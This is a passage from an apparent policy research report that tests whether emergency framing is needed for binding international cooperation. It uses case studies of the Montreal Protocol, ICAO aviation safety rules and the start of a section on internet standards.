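Even if the ozone hole influenced the talks, it may not have persuaded anyone that humankind's survival was at stake. According to Futerman's summary, Sears counted ozone as a partly successful humanity securitization, along with nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. But his in-depth case studies covered atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI, not ozone, according to the dissertation abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

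Some evidence supports his classification. *Second Only to Nuclear War*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, examines how climate scientists came to use language that evoked human extinction around the time of a 1988 conference in Toronto, and traces this framing to the earlier controversies over nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The economist James Hammitt, whom Sunstein quotes, also cited the risk of "global-scale catastrophic damages" as a reason to regulate CFCs even without a formal cost-benefit analysis.

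In 1985, American officials warned other governments of catastrophe, pointing to a new theory that ozone might suddenly collapse. European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering" and continued to reject controls. In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a securitizing move that failed because the audience did not accept it. The episode weakens the idea that warnings of disaster produced the treaty, since the Europeans who dismissed such warnings still signed it two years later.

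Floyd's definition does not require a consenting audience, but meeting it would still take evidence that the United States changed its policy because of the feared collapse. The country had backed international controls since 1983, before its officials began to stress the theory.

The demands of those who supported limits are more telling than their language. They wanted production ceilings, several years to adapt and exemptions for essential uses. They argued that delay would make later measures more expensive because some CFCs last a century or more. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to "precautionary measures" against harm to health and the environment. This approach is close to what Corry calls riskification.

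Despite the danger, officials in Washington had an ordinary political argument about cost that lasted for months. Supporters of a strong treaty won partly because an economic study supported their case. The study's forecast of millions of skin cancer deaths was alarming, but governments routinely weigh deaths against costs when they set rules for roads and medicines.

### From a cut to a phase-out

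The limits agreed in 1987 would not have saved the ozone layer. Models of the time suggested that halving CFC use would nearly be enough, but they left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which turned out to cause most of the damage over Antarctica. Because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long, chlorine would also have kept building up even at half the emissions.

In March 1988, a NASA panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes and confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. The report appeared six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, so it can help explain only what came next, although Sunstein lists it among the findings that prepared the way for the talks. Early that March, DuPont's chairman had told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. Later that month, the company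 announced it would stop making CFCs.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. The European Community, which had wanted only a freeze three years earlier, now asked for a clear timetable to reach zero. In 1992 the parties brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The crisis explains the London decision better than the 1987 cut. By 1990, scientists had traced a visible loss of ozone to its cause and found signs of the same process over Europe and North America. But companies also had other reasons to change their minds. In Maxwell and Weiner's words, ICI had come to see "potential commercial opportunities" in the substitutes. The treaty had already given ICI's competitors a reason to develop substitutes too.

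So the case gives some support to the advantage claim. Governments accepted a binding limit while they were still arguing about the evidence, but they accepted an adequate one only after scientists had shown that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer. It is impossible to know whether they would have accepted an adequate limit without the ozone hole, perhaps a decade later.

### What the United States stood to gain

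The estimates available to American officials help explain why a conservative administration pressed for such a strict treaty. The table gives the EPA's figures from the time, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). Monetary values are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
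| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from lives saved. Without controls, the agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataracts. With CFC use cut in half, it expected about 200,000 deaths and two million cases of cataracts.

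On these figures, acting alone would have brought the United States $65 in benefits for every dollar it spent. Even if the agency had overestimated the benefits sixtyfold, unilateral action would have paid for itself. A government in that position, like the state in the two-state example that values its own limit at more than the limit costs, does not need to trust anyone else before it acts.

The last row of the table shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. It expected other countries to produce a growing share of the world's CFCs, so acting alone would have given partial protection for a few decades and made almost no difference by 2100. If other countries joined, the benefits to the United States would be more than two and a half times as large, at no extra cost.

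These estimates were fragile. They counted deaths almost two centuries into the future, and the analysts gave those deaths considerable weight by choosing a low discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. Sunstein also allows that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. Daniel Magraw, in a comment accompanying a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. But these objections don't affect Sunstein's main argument that officials believed the treaty was a bargain and acted on that belief.

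The estimated return for the world as a whole was good but less spectacular. Drawing on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein gives costs of $235 billion up to 2060 and benefits of about $1.1 trillion, or nearly five dollars for every dollar spent. That estimate covers a much shorter period and includes about 333,500 averted deaths from skin cancer.

Sunstein concludes that protecting the ozone layer was never a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a cooperation problem, because the United States and several other countries would have gained by cutting CFCs on their own. He exaggerates when he says that the United States had essentially met the treaty's requirements in advance. The treaty measured cuts from 1986, eight years after the American aerosol ban, so American companies got no credit for the ban and still had to halve what they sold for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

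His conclusion also applies poorly to the countries that had to be persuaded. Britain expected real losses. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many governments in Africa and Asia had much less to gain than the American government did. Governments that wanted their people to own refrigerators had good reason to let other countries make the sacrifice. For these countries, ozone was much closer to a cooperation problem, and the treaty had to give them reasons to join.

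### Trade, money and majority votes

The treaty's negotiators worried that production would move to countries that did not join. DuPont had warned of this, since it stood to lose customers to any foreign factory that kept making cheap CFCs. Barrett puts more weight on this danger than Sunstein does and attributes much of the treaty's success to how it was enforced.

The main safeguard was the trade measure in Article 4. Members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from nonmembers within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Bans on exports to nonmembers and on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, were to follow in the 1990s. Nonmembers that could show they were keeping to the limits were exempt, which made the rule easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer rather than for members' industries.

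The trade measure became stronger as membership grew, because governments outside the treaty had fewer countries left to trade with. The treaty also could not take effect until at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so early members did not have to cut back while most of the market carried on as before. Because nearly every country eventually joined, members rarely had reason to use the trade bans, which makes it hard to measure how much the threat of them contributed.

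Developing countries had a strong argument about fairness. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

This was not enough for China and India, which stayed out until the parties agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into the fund, which covers developing countries' extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and each group has seven seats on its executive committee. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The discovery of the hole, the proof of its cause and the trade measure had all come earlier, so the two countries probably joined because of the offer of money.

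An unusual voting rule allowed the parties to tighten limits as the science advanced. If they have exhausted every effort to reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds majority. Since 1990, that majority has also had to include most of the developing countries and most of the industrial countries that vote. Such an adjustment binds every party after six months, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

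In practice, the parties have made adjustments by consensus. The rule still counts against the claim that emergency framing is necessary, because governments agreed in 1987 that other parties could tighten their obligations without their consent.

The industry was also easy to regulate. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply without policing everyone who used them. American companies had begun looking for substitutes after the aerosol ban, and by 1986 they had made real progress.

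Scholars still disagree about why DuPont, the company with the most to lose from a ban on CFCs, changed sides. CFCs were not very profitable, and the company had its reputation to consider. A ban also gave it a way to profit from substitutes, which were more expensive and would sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont may have expected to do better than its foreign competitors in that market, and some Europeans suspected that American producers had already developed the substitutes in secret.

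The Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987 and ratified it in November 1988, during the Cold War. It had won a concession in Montreal that let it count factories already under construction as part of its allowance. Two hostile great powers can therefore accept the same binding limits. But CFCs would not have helped either side win a war, and governments exempted military uses of the controlled chemicals, such as halon fire extinguishers on submarines and aircraft.

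### Secret production and a new class of chemicals

The treaty's most serious known case of cheating came to light in 2018, three decades after the signing. Scientists reported that atmospheric CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, was falling much more slowly than expected. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody was making it in secret.

Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China. In 2019, researchers used weather patterns to trace roughly half of the increase in emissions to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and emissions soon fell to about their earlier level.

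According to South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*, the head of a Washington research group credited the treaty's monitoring with detecting the problem, and those responsible then corrected it without admitting guilt. Some of the illegal gas remains in foam and will leak out over many years. The parties could therefore detect a large violation and end it without a public confrontation, but the violation went unnoticed for several years.

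New violations may be getting harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that scientists are losing the means to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery.

The parties have also extended the treaty to chemicals that do not harm ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to cut HFC use by 80 percent or more over about three decades. According to WMO, 164 parties have ratified the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

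The Kigali Amendment is a weak test of whether binding cooperation requires emergency framing, because by 2016 politicians had been warning of a climate emergency for years. Those warnings had not produced comparable binding limits on carbon dioxide. Limits on HFCs were easier to negotiate because the Montreal Protocol already had a fund, a reporting system and the trust of its members, and because industry again had alternatives.

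The amendment has its own problems with emissions and funding. Emissions of one gas, HFC-23, appear to be higher than governments report, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), down from $965 million for the previous three years.

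The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The concentration of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Weather changes the hole's size from year to year, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

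About every four years, an international panel of scientists assesses the ozone layer's recovery for the parties. In 2022 it expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept their policies. The panel has published the executive summary of its next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

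Newer research suggests that the ozone layer may recover later than projected. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are delaying the recovery. The delay could be as long as a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

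### Whether the treaty refutes the necessity claim

The protocol easily qualifies as binding. Governments accepted legal duties, companies closed profitable production lines, and the parties have ended almost all use of the chemicals the treaty first covered. Without a treaty, the United States might still have made many of its cuts, but Britain, China and India would almost certainly have done less.

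The Montreal Protocol also refutes the narrow necessity claim, that a security frame must come first. Some scientists and officials spoke of catastrophe, but the European governments they most needed to persuade rejected the warning, and the Americans decided largely by comparing costs with benefits. Sears's classification is the main reason to doubt this conclusion. Defending it would require showing that the governments that signed in 1987 believed humankind's survival was in danger, and the record of the talks is evidence against this.

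The ozone case doesn't refute the wide version of the claim, which accepts a disaster in place of a security frame. The hole was a damaging event that became public before the signing, and Litfin may be right that it changed what governments thought prudent. The timetable agreed in Vienna and the American economic study suggest that some limit was possible without the hole, but they don't prove that governments would have agreed to one. The case for the hole's influence is even stronger for the 1990 phase-out.

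The protocol's main weakness as a test case is that the problem was relatively easy. Of the features compared, only the number of parties made cooperation difficult, and even so, a few companies controlled most of the supply. The largest consumer stood to gain even if it acted alone, so it had little reason to cheat. Complying cost little because substitutes arrived quickly, and air samples could eventually reveal a violation anywhere in the world. A supporter of emergency framing can accept this history and still argue that states will give up a technology that brings them power only if they are afraid.

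## Civil aviation safety

Unlike refrigerants, aircraft give countries military power. Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to write rules for civil flying, while Allied bombers were destroying German cities. The treaty they concluded on 7 December, usually called the Chicago Convention, now has 193 member states and is the legal basis for international flight safety.

The delegates in Chicago dealt with the military problem by excluding military aircraft from the rules. Article 3 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (PacLII, 1944) covers only civil aircraft and exempts those in military, customs and police services. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil flights when they write rules for these exempt aircraft. Because no air force gave anything up, the convention can't show whether states would limit a weapon without an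 emergency, but it can show whether they would accept binding rules on the civilian use of a technology that also helps win wars.

### How a standard becomes binding

The convention itself contains few safety rules. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency in Montreal, and required ICAO's Council, made up of a few dozen elected member states, to write safety standards. These fill 19 annexes on subjects such as pilots' licences, aircraft design and air traffic control.

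A new standard needs a two-thirds vote of the Council. ICAO then sends it to every member, and it normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of members (97 of 193) register their disapproval. No parliament has to ratify the standard, whereas an amendment to the convention itself needs ratification by at least two-thirds of the members and binds only those that ratify it.

Article 38 of the Chicago Convention leaves states most of their sovereignty over aviation standards. A state may depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary. Each state judges this for itself and may reject any number of standards. It only has to notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days if the standard is a new amendment, so that ICAO can tell the other members. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's tightened limits bind even the states that voted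 against them.

Under the Chicago Convention, states cannot opt out of the Council's rules of the air over the high seas, where Article 12 makes them compulsory and no country's own rules apply. The treaty's own articles also bind every member until it leaves, which takes a year's notice. But Article 89 frees a government from these obligations in wartime, or when it declares a national emergency and notifies the Council.

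A country can lawfully opt out of an ICAO standard by notifying ICAO, but Article 33 makes compliance close to compulsory for any country that wants an international airline. Suppose a country stops requiring medical examinations for its airline pilots. Article 33 requires other countries to recognize a pilot's licence only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, the pilots' licences would have to state what was missing, and the pilots would need permission from each foreign country they entered. They could still fly at home, so a country that keeps its aircraft within its borders can treat the standard as optional.

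### Audits, downgrades and bans

For the first half-century, governments rarely checked whether the holders of other countries' certificates met the standards those certificates required. That changed when a foreign airliner's crash in New York led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to start assessing other countries' regulators. The FAA's account dates the crash to 1991, but it probably refers to Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian airliner that ran out of fuel and crashed on its way to Kennedy Airport in January 1990, killing 73 people.

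The FAA's assessment programme formally began in August 1992. By 1994 the agency had examined more than 30 regulators and found two-thirds of them deficient in some way at the first visit, according to its *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994). Many improved after talks with the Americans, but several did not, and the FAA then began to publish its ratings. The sample covered only countries whose airlines flew to the United States or wanted to, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the world. Still, it shows that states had broken their legal duties for years with little consequence.

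The programme's power comes from Article 6, under which no airline may run a scheduled international service into a country without that country's permission. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team of inspectors and a lawyer typically spends a week with the foreign regulator. They check it against ICAO's eight elements of safety oversight, which include its laws, the training of its staff and its ability to resolve safety problems. A country that fails any of the eight goes into Category 2, and its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add to them. The inspectors judge the country by ICAO's standards rather than American ones, and they do not rate individual airlines.

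ICAO also runs audits. It made them compulsory for all members in 1999 and publishes scores for each country, but it cannot bar airlines from any market. Since 2006 the European Union has kept a public list of airlines that may not fly to its member states, and it can list every airline from a country if it distrusts the regulator there. It banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and did not clear the last of them until 2018.

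These penalties work like the Montreal Protocol's trade measure, except that each large market decides on its own whether to impose them. This makes enforcement quicker than it would be through an ICAO vote, but also unequal. A small country that doubted American oversight could in principle refuse American airlines, but it would probably lose more than they would.

### Mexico's downgrade

Mexico is an example of what this pressure can achieve. American inspectors reassessed its regulator between October 2020 and February 2021, and on 25 May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the country to Category 2. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) states that Mexico fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas but does not list them. The agency never made the details public, according to Travel Weekly's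 *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*. Mexico's transport minister later told legislators that there were 39 deficiencies, the newspaper Milenio (2022) reported.

Mexican airlines could no longer add routes or flights to the United States, or put larger aircraft on the routes they had. American airlines also had to stop selling seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights, an arrangement known as code-sharing. Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could still put its code on Delta's, according to AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021).

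American airlines were free to expand, and they did. Argus Media's *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) calculates that the three main Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent before the downgrade to about 27 percent in the first half of 2023. The downgrade may not explain the whole fall, but one would expect a ban on new routes in a growing market to reduce their share.

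The regulator had long been weak. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010, when it suggested a regulator with technical authority and more independence from the transport ministry. Mexico created one in 2019. Two years later, the new agency still had no way of measuring progress towards its own goals, according to *Desempeño de la Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil*, a report by the federal audit office (Auditoría Superior de la Federación). The agency told the auditors that it had written between 77 and 90 percent of each of four recent ICAO amendments into national rules, and none of a fifth amendment.

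Fixing all this took more than two years. American experts visited repeatedly to help, and the FAA carried out at least seven reviews, one of which Mexico reportedly failed, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*. In April 2023, the lower house of Mexico's Congress voted 470 to none, with one abstention, to change the aviation laws and give the regulator power to issue technical rules. The FAA restored Mexico's top rating on 14 September, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

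In the lower house's own summary of the April debate (Cámara de Diputados, 2023), deputies from seven parties talked about tourism, jobs and the 35 new routes that American airlines had announced while Mexico's could open none. Some mentioned passengers' safety, but nobody is reported as saying that the country's survival was at stake. Loss of market share was enough to unite parties that disagreed bitterly about the part of the same bill that prepared the way for a state airline.

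But the pressure was less effective at making reforms last. Mexico had also passed reforms to escape its 2010 downgrade, and it was downgraded again 11 years later. One deputy warned his colleagues that the new law would not be enough without more money for the regulator.

### Investigating accidents without blame

Article 26 of the convention requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry and share its findings with the country that registered the aircraft. Annex 13, which the Council first adopted in 1951, sets out how to conduct the inquiry. The inquiry's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Countries that designed, built or operated the aircraft may send representatives, who see the evidence and can comment on the draft report. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one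 within a year.

Accident investigations under Annex 13 do not assign blame because a pilot who expects to go to prison for admitting a mistake has good reason to hide it, and the next crew may then repeat it. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings in court. Many national prosecutors still open their own cases, which the annex cannot prevent.

Under this system, investigators and regulators treat a crash as a technical problem. Investigators recommend changes to a valve, a checklist or a training course, and regulators decide whether to require them. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the crash is a crisis, but the response stays within ordinary regulation.

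Flying has become far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. ICAO's rules account for only part of this change, because engines, radar and flight simulators also improved. The table gives ICAO's figures for scheduled commercial flights in the last three years. They come from ICAO (2025), ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* and the Flight Safety Foundation, a research group.

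| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

ICAO's accident count includes events in which nobody dies, such as turbulence breaking a passenger's leg. The rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. Deaths still rose, because the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 260 people. Fatal crashes are so rare that one year's death toll is a poor measure of the trend.

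Slow investigations are a weak point. India's inquiry into the Ahmedabad crash was still under way when ICAO released its figures in July 2026, more than a year after the crash. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained that late reports hold back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition depends on regulators trusting each other's work, and much of that trust disappeared within three days in March 2019.

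A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The FAA had certified the aircraft, leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and other regulators had largely relied on the FAA's judgement.

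China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The European Union and many others followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. ICAO did not vote on the matter. Article 9 of the convention allows such restrictions. A state may immediately restrict flights over its territory in the interest of public safety if it treats all foreign aircraft alike. Article 33 also requires states to recognize a certificate only when the standards behind it are high enough.

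China's motives may have been mixed, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner. Those motives cannot explain why Canada, Australia and Britain, all close allies of the United States, also grounded the aircraft. They had decided that an American certificate was no longer enough evidence that it was safe.

Restoring trust took much longer. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, but the European regulator did its own review, set further conditions and did not clear it until January 2021. China approved the changes in December 2021, and its airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft only in 2023. Regulators repeated work that mutual recognition was supposed to make unnecessary, and Boeing lost billions of dollars.

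Even so, the breakdown was limited. Countries kept accepting American certificates for thousands of other aircraft and did not withdraw from any treaty. Regulators acting separately also forced the most powerful of them to change course, which shows that enforcement in aviation does not run only from large markets to small ones. They acted because they feared another crash, so the episode is better evidence for the influence of a crisis than for cooperation by ordinary means.

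### Safety rules and security rules

Governments made another set of aviation rules after hijackings, bombings and the shooting down of airliners. Comparing these rules with ordinary safety rules is a rough test of what emergency framing adds, because the same states wrote both, mostly through the same organization.

The international agreements on aviation security followed a series of hijackings. There were about 80 attempts in 1969 alone, and in September 1970 Palestinian militants blew up three empty airliners at an airstrip in Jordan in front of the press. That December, governments signed the Hague Convention, which requires a state that catches a suspected hijacker to extradite the suspect or submit the case for prosecution. The Montreal Convention of 1971 (unrelated to the ozone treaty) applied the same requirement to bombings and other sabotage. In 1974 ICAO's Council adopted Annex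 17, which sets standards for airport and airline security.

After Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. ICAO's members met in a special session and on 10 May 1984 added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention. The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, without altering their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. Because this was a treaty amendment, it took effect only on 1 October 1998, and only for states that had ratified it, according to a note in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

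The table sets these rules beside two safety standards that also followed accidents.

| Rule | What prompted it | Adopted | Took effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tests for pilots and controllers | Collision near Delhi, November 1996 | March 2003 | March 2008 | Members that do not opt out |
| Regular tracking of airliners over oceans | Loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, March 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | Members that do not opt out |
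| Hague Convention | Hijackings of the late 1960s and 1970 | December 1970 | October 1971 | States that ratify |
| Annex 17 | Hijackings and bombings | March 1974 | February 1975 | Members that do not opt out |
| Article 3 bis | Flight 007, September 1983 | May 1984 | October 1998 | States that ratify |
| Stricter Annex 17 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | December 2001 | July 2002 | Members that do not opt out |

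Governments adopted the rules faster when they saw the event as an attack rather than an accident. After 11 September 2001, the Council took less than three months to tighten Annex 17 and extend it to domestic flights, while the English requirement for pilots took more than six years. The table lists a few well-known rules rather than a fair sample, and a language test for every international pilot is harder to organize than a security order. But the difference is large enough to support the advantage claim on speed.

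The security rules have no greater legal force than other aviation standards, since a state can opt out of a standard in Annex 17 just as it can opt out of one on runway lights. How soon a rule took effect depended heavily on the procedure governments chose. Article 3 bis, the rule with the most dramatic origin, took 14 years to be ratified, while the stricter Annex 17 took effect in months through the procedure governments had set up in 1944.

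Compliance is harder to compare. Hijackings from the United States to Cuba fell sharply in 1973, after American airports began to screen every passenger and Cuba agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. The two changes came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. That year, governments also failed to agree on penalties for states that sheltered hijackers. The deal with Cuba does show that hostile states can cooperate against a danger that concerns them both.

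Armed forces have continued to shoot down airliners. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and a Russian missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Those who fired usually seem to have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and a ban on deliberate attacks does little to prevent mistakes. In May 2025, ICAO's Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations in the case of Flight 17. This was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members, and it had no means of making Russia pay compensation.

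National security also makes accidents harder to investigate. The Soviet Union recovered the flight recorders of Flight 007 and hid them, so ICAO's first inquiry did not have them. Russia released them only after the Soviet Union collapsed. ICAO's security audits, which began in 2002, are confidential too, because a published list of weak airports would help an attacker. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents passengers and foreign legislators from applying the pressure that helped change Mexico's laws.

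### Whether war and accidents did the work

The Chicago Convention did not depend on a security framing. Its preamble says that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security", but its safety articles require only ordinary regulation.

Some governments did propose extraordinary measures for civil aviation. At the Geneva disarmament conference in the early 1930s, France and others wanted to put it under international control because airliners could be turned into bombers. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes at Chicago in 1944, partly for the same reason. Both proposals failed, even though they appealed to a threat to peace and the second came during the Second World War. States agreed instead on common licences and signals.

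A defender of the wide necessity claim can answer that the Second World War was the crisis, and some evidence supports this. The first treaty with common technical standards for aircraft, the Paris Convention of 1919, also followed a world war. The Havana Convention of 1928, which American states negotiated in peacetime, had no such standards. The Second World War also left the Allies with airfields across the world, thousands of transport aircraft and the habit of working together.

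The conference's failures count against this explanation. Delegates spent much of their time on a commercial dispute. The United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain, whose airlines were much weaker, wanted an international body to share out the traffic. They could not settle it, and countries have negotiated routes mostly in pairs ever since. Governments discussed safety and traffic rights during the same war but agreed only on safety, where they had little to lose, so the nature of the problem explains the outcome better than the crisis does. Wartime also did not bring in every great power. The Soviet Union withdrew from the conference just before it opened and did not join ICAO until 1970.

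Accidents did more to shape the system after 1944. They prompted many of the later standards, as well as the American assessments and the European list. Without them, states' compliance might have gone largely unchecked. But the Council had adopted its first standards on licensing and airworthiness by 1949, drawing mainly on existing practice. Since 2013 an annex on safety management has also required states to look for hazards before anyone is hurt, which is riskification in Corry's sense. Most of the crashes killed fewer people than die on the world's roads in a day, and they led to rule changes only because an organization with the power to make those changes already existed.

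Aviation therefore refutes the narrow necessity claim, at least for civilian uses of a technology. It does not clearly refute the wide claim, because it is impossible to know whether states would have agreed to the treaty without the war, or developed it as they did without the later crashes.

Aviation safety is also an easier case than a limit on a weapon, partly because no state has had to give up an aircraft that it needed for its defence. Every country with an international airline wants other countries to accept its pilots and aircraft, so common standards are largely a coordination problem. Governments are tempted to cheat by hiring too few inspectors, which saves money, and two-thirds of the regulators in the early American assessments fell short on oversight. Foreign inspectors can find the cheating in a week, and a government can fix it by paying for more inspectors and passing a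 new law.

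## Technical coordination of the internet

The internet's technical rules, unlike aviation standards, are not backed by a treaty or by inspectors who can close a market to countries that don't comply. Engineers write most of the rules in meetings that anyone may join. Yet almost every network in the world follows the same basic rules, which is why opponents of emergency framing cite the internet as a precedent.

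The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that belong to different companies, universities and governments. Their computers need shared formats and procedures, called protocols, to exchange data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body without formal members, writes many of the most important ones. The two core protocols, together known as TCP/IP, are the Internet Protocol (IP), which labels each packet of data with the addresses of its sender and receiver, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which puts the packets back in order and requests any that went missing.

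Names and addresses have to be unique, or data would reach the wrong machine. Since soon after its creation in 1998, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, has managed the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr. It also allocates blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which pass them on to networks. Before ICANN, a single person did this work for decades, according to Lischewski's *More than Names and Numbers?* (2022).

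Network operators handle routing, the choice of path for each packet. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass this information on.

People disagree about how much power this gives ICANN. John Curran, an experienced internet engineer, argued on an ICANN mailing list in 2016 that ICANN is only a coordination body, and a critic replied that it also sets policy. Some of its decisions do create losers. For example, South American governments and the retailer Amazon fought for years over who should control the domain ending .amazon.

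### How a standard takes hold

Anyone can propose a standard by posting an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. A working group then argues over the text, mostly by email, until its chair finds "rough consensus". The chair decides this by judging whether the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people remain unconvinced, rather than by counting votes. After a last round of comments from the whole IETF, a steering group approves the text and an editor publishes it as a numbered document called an RFC. It can later advance from "Proposed Standard" to "Internet Standard" if independent programmers have built versions that work together and many people use them, though many successful protocols never do.

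Companies that ignore shared internet protocols face no fine, but they may lose their customers. A hypothetical internet provider with 100,000 customers who each pay $30 a month would have $36 million in annual revenue. Switching to its own protocol might save it $1 million a year, but its customers could no longer reach other people's websites or email. If 90 percent of them left, the provider would lose $32.4 million a year in revenue.

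The benefit of adopting a network standard depends on how many others already use it. When few do, a newcomer gains little by joining, so somebody has to move first. The US Department of Defense did this for TCP/IP. It paid for the protocols' development in the 1970s, made them its standard for military networks in 1982, and required the few hundred computers on its experimental network, the ARPANET, to switch by 1 January 1983. In mid-1982, the network's managers disabled the old protocol for a day to hurry those who had not yet switched.

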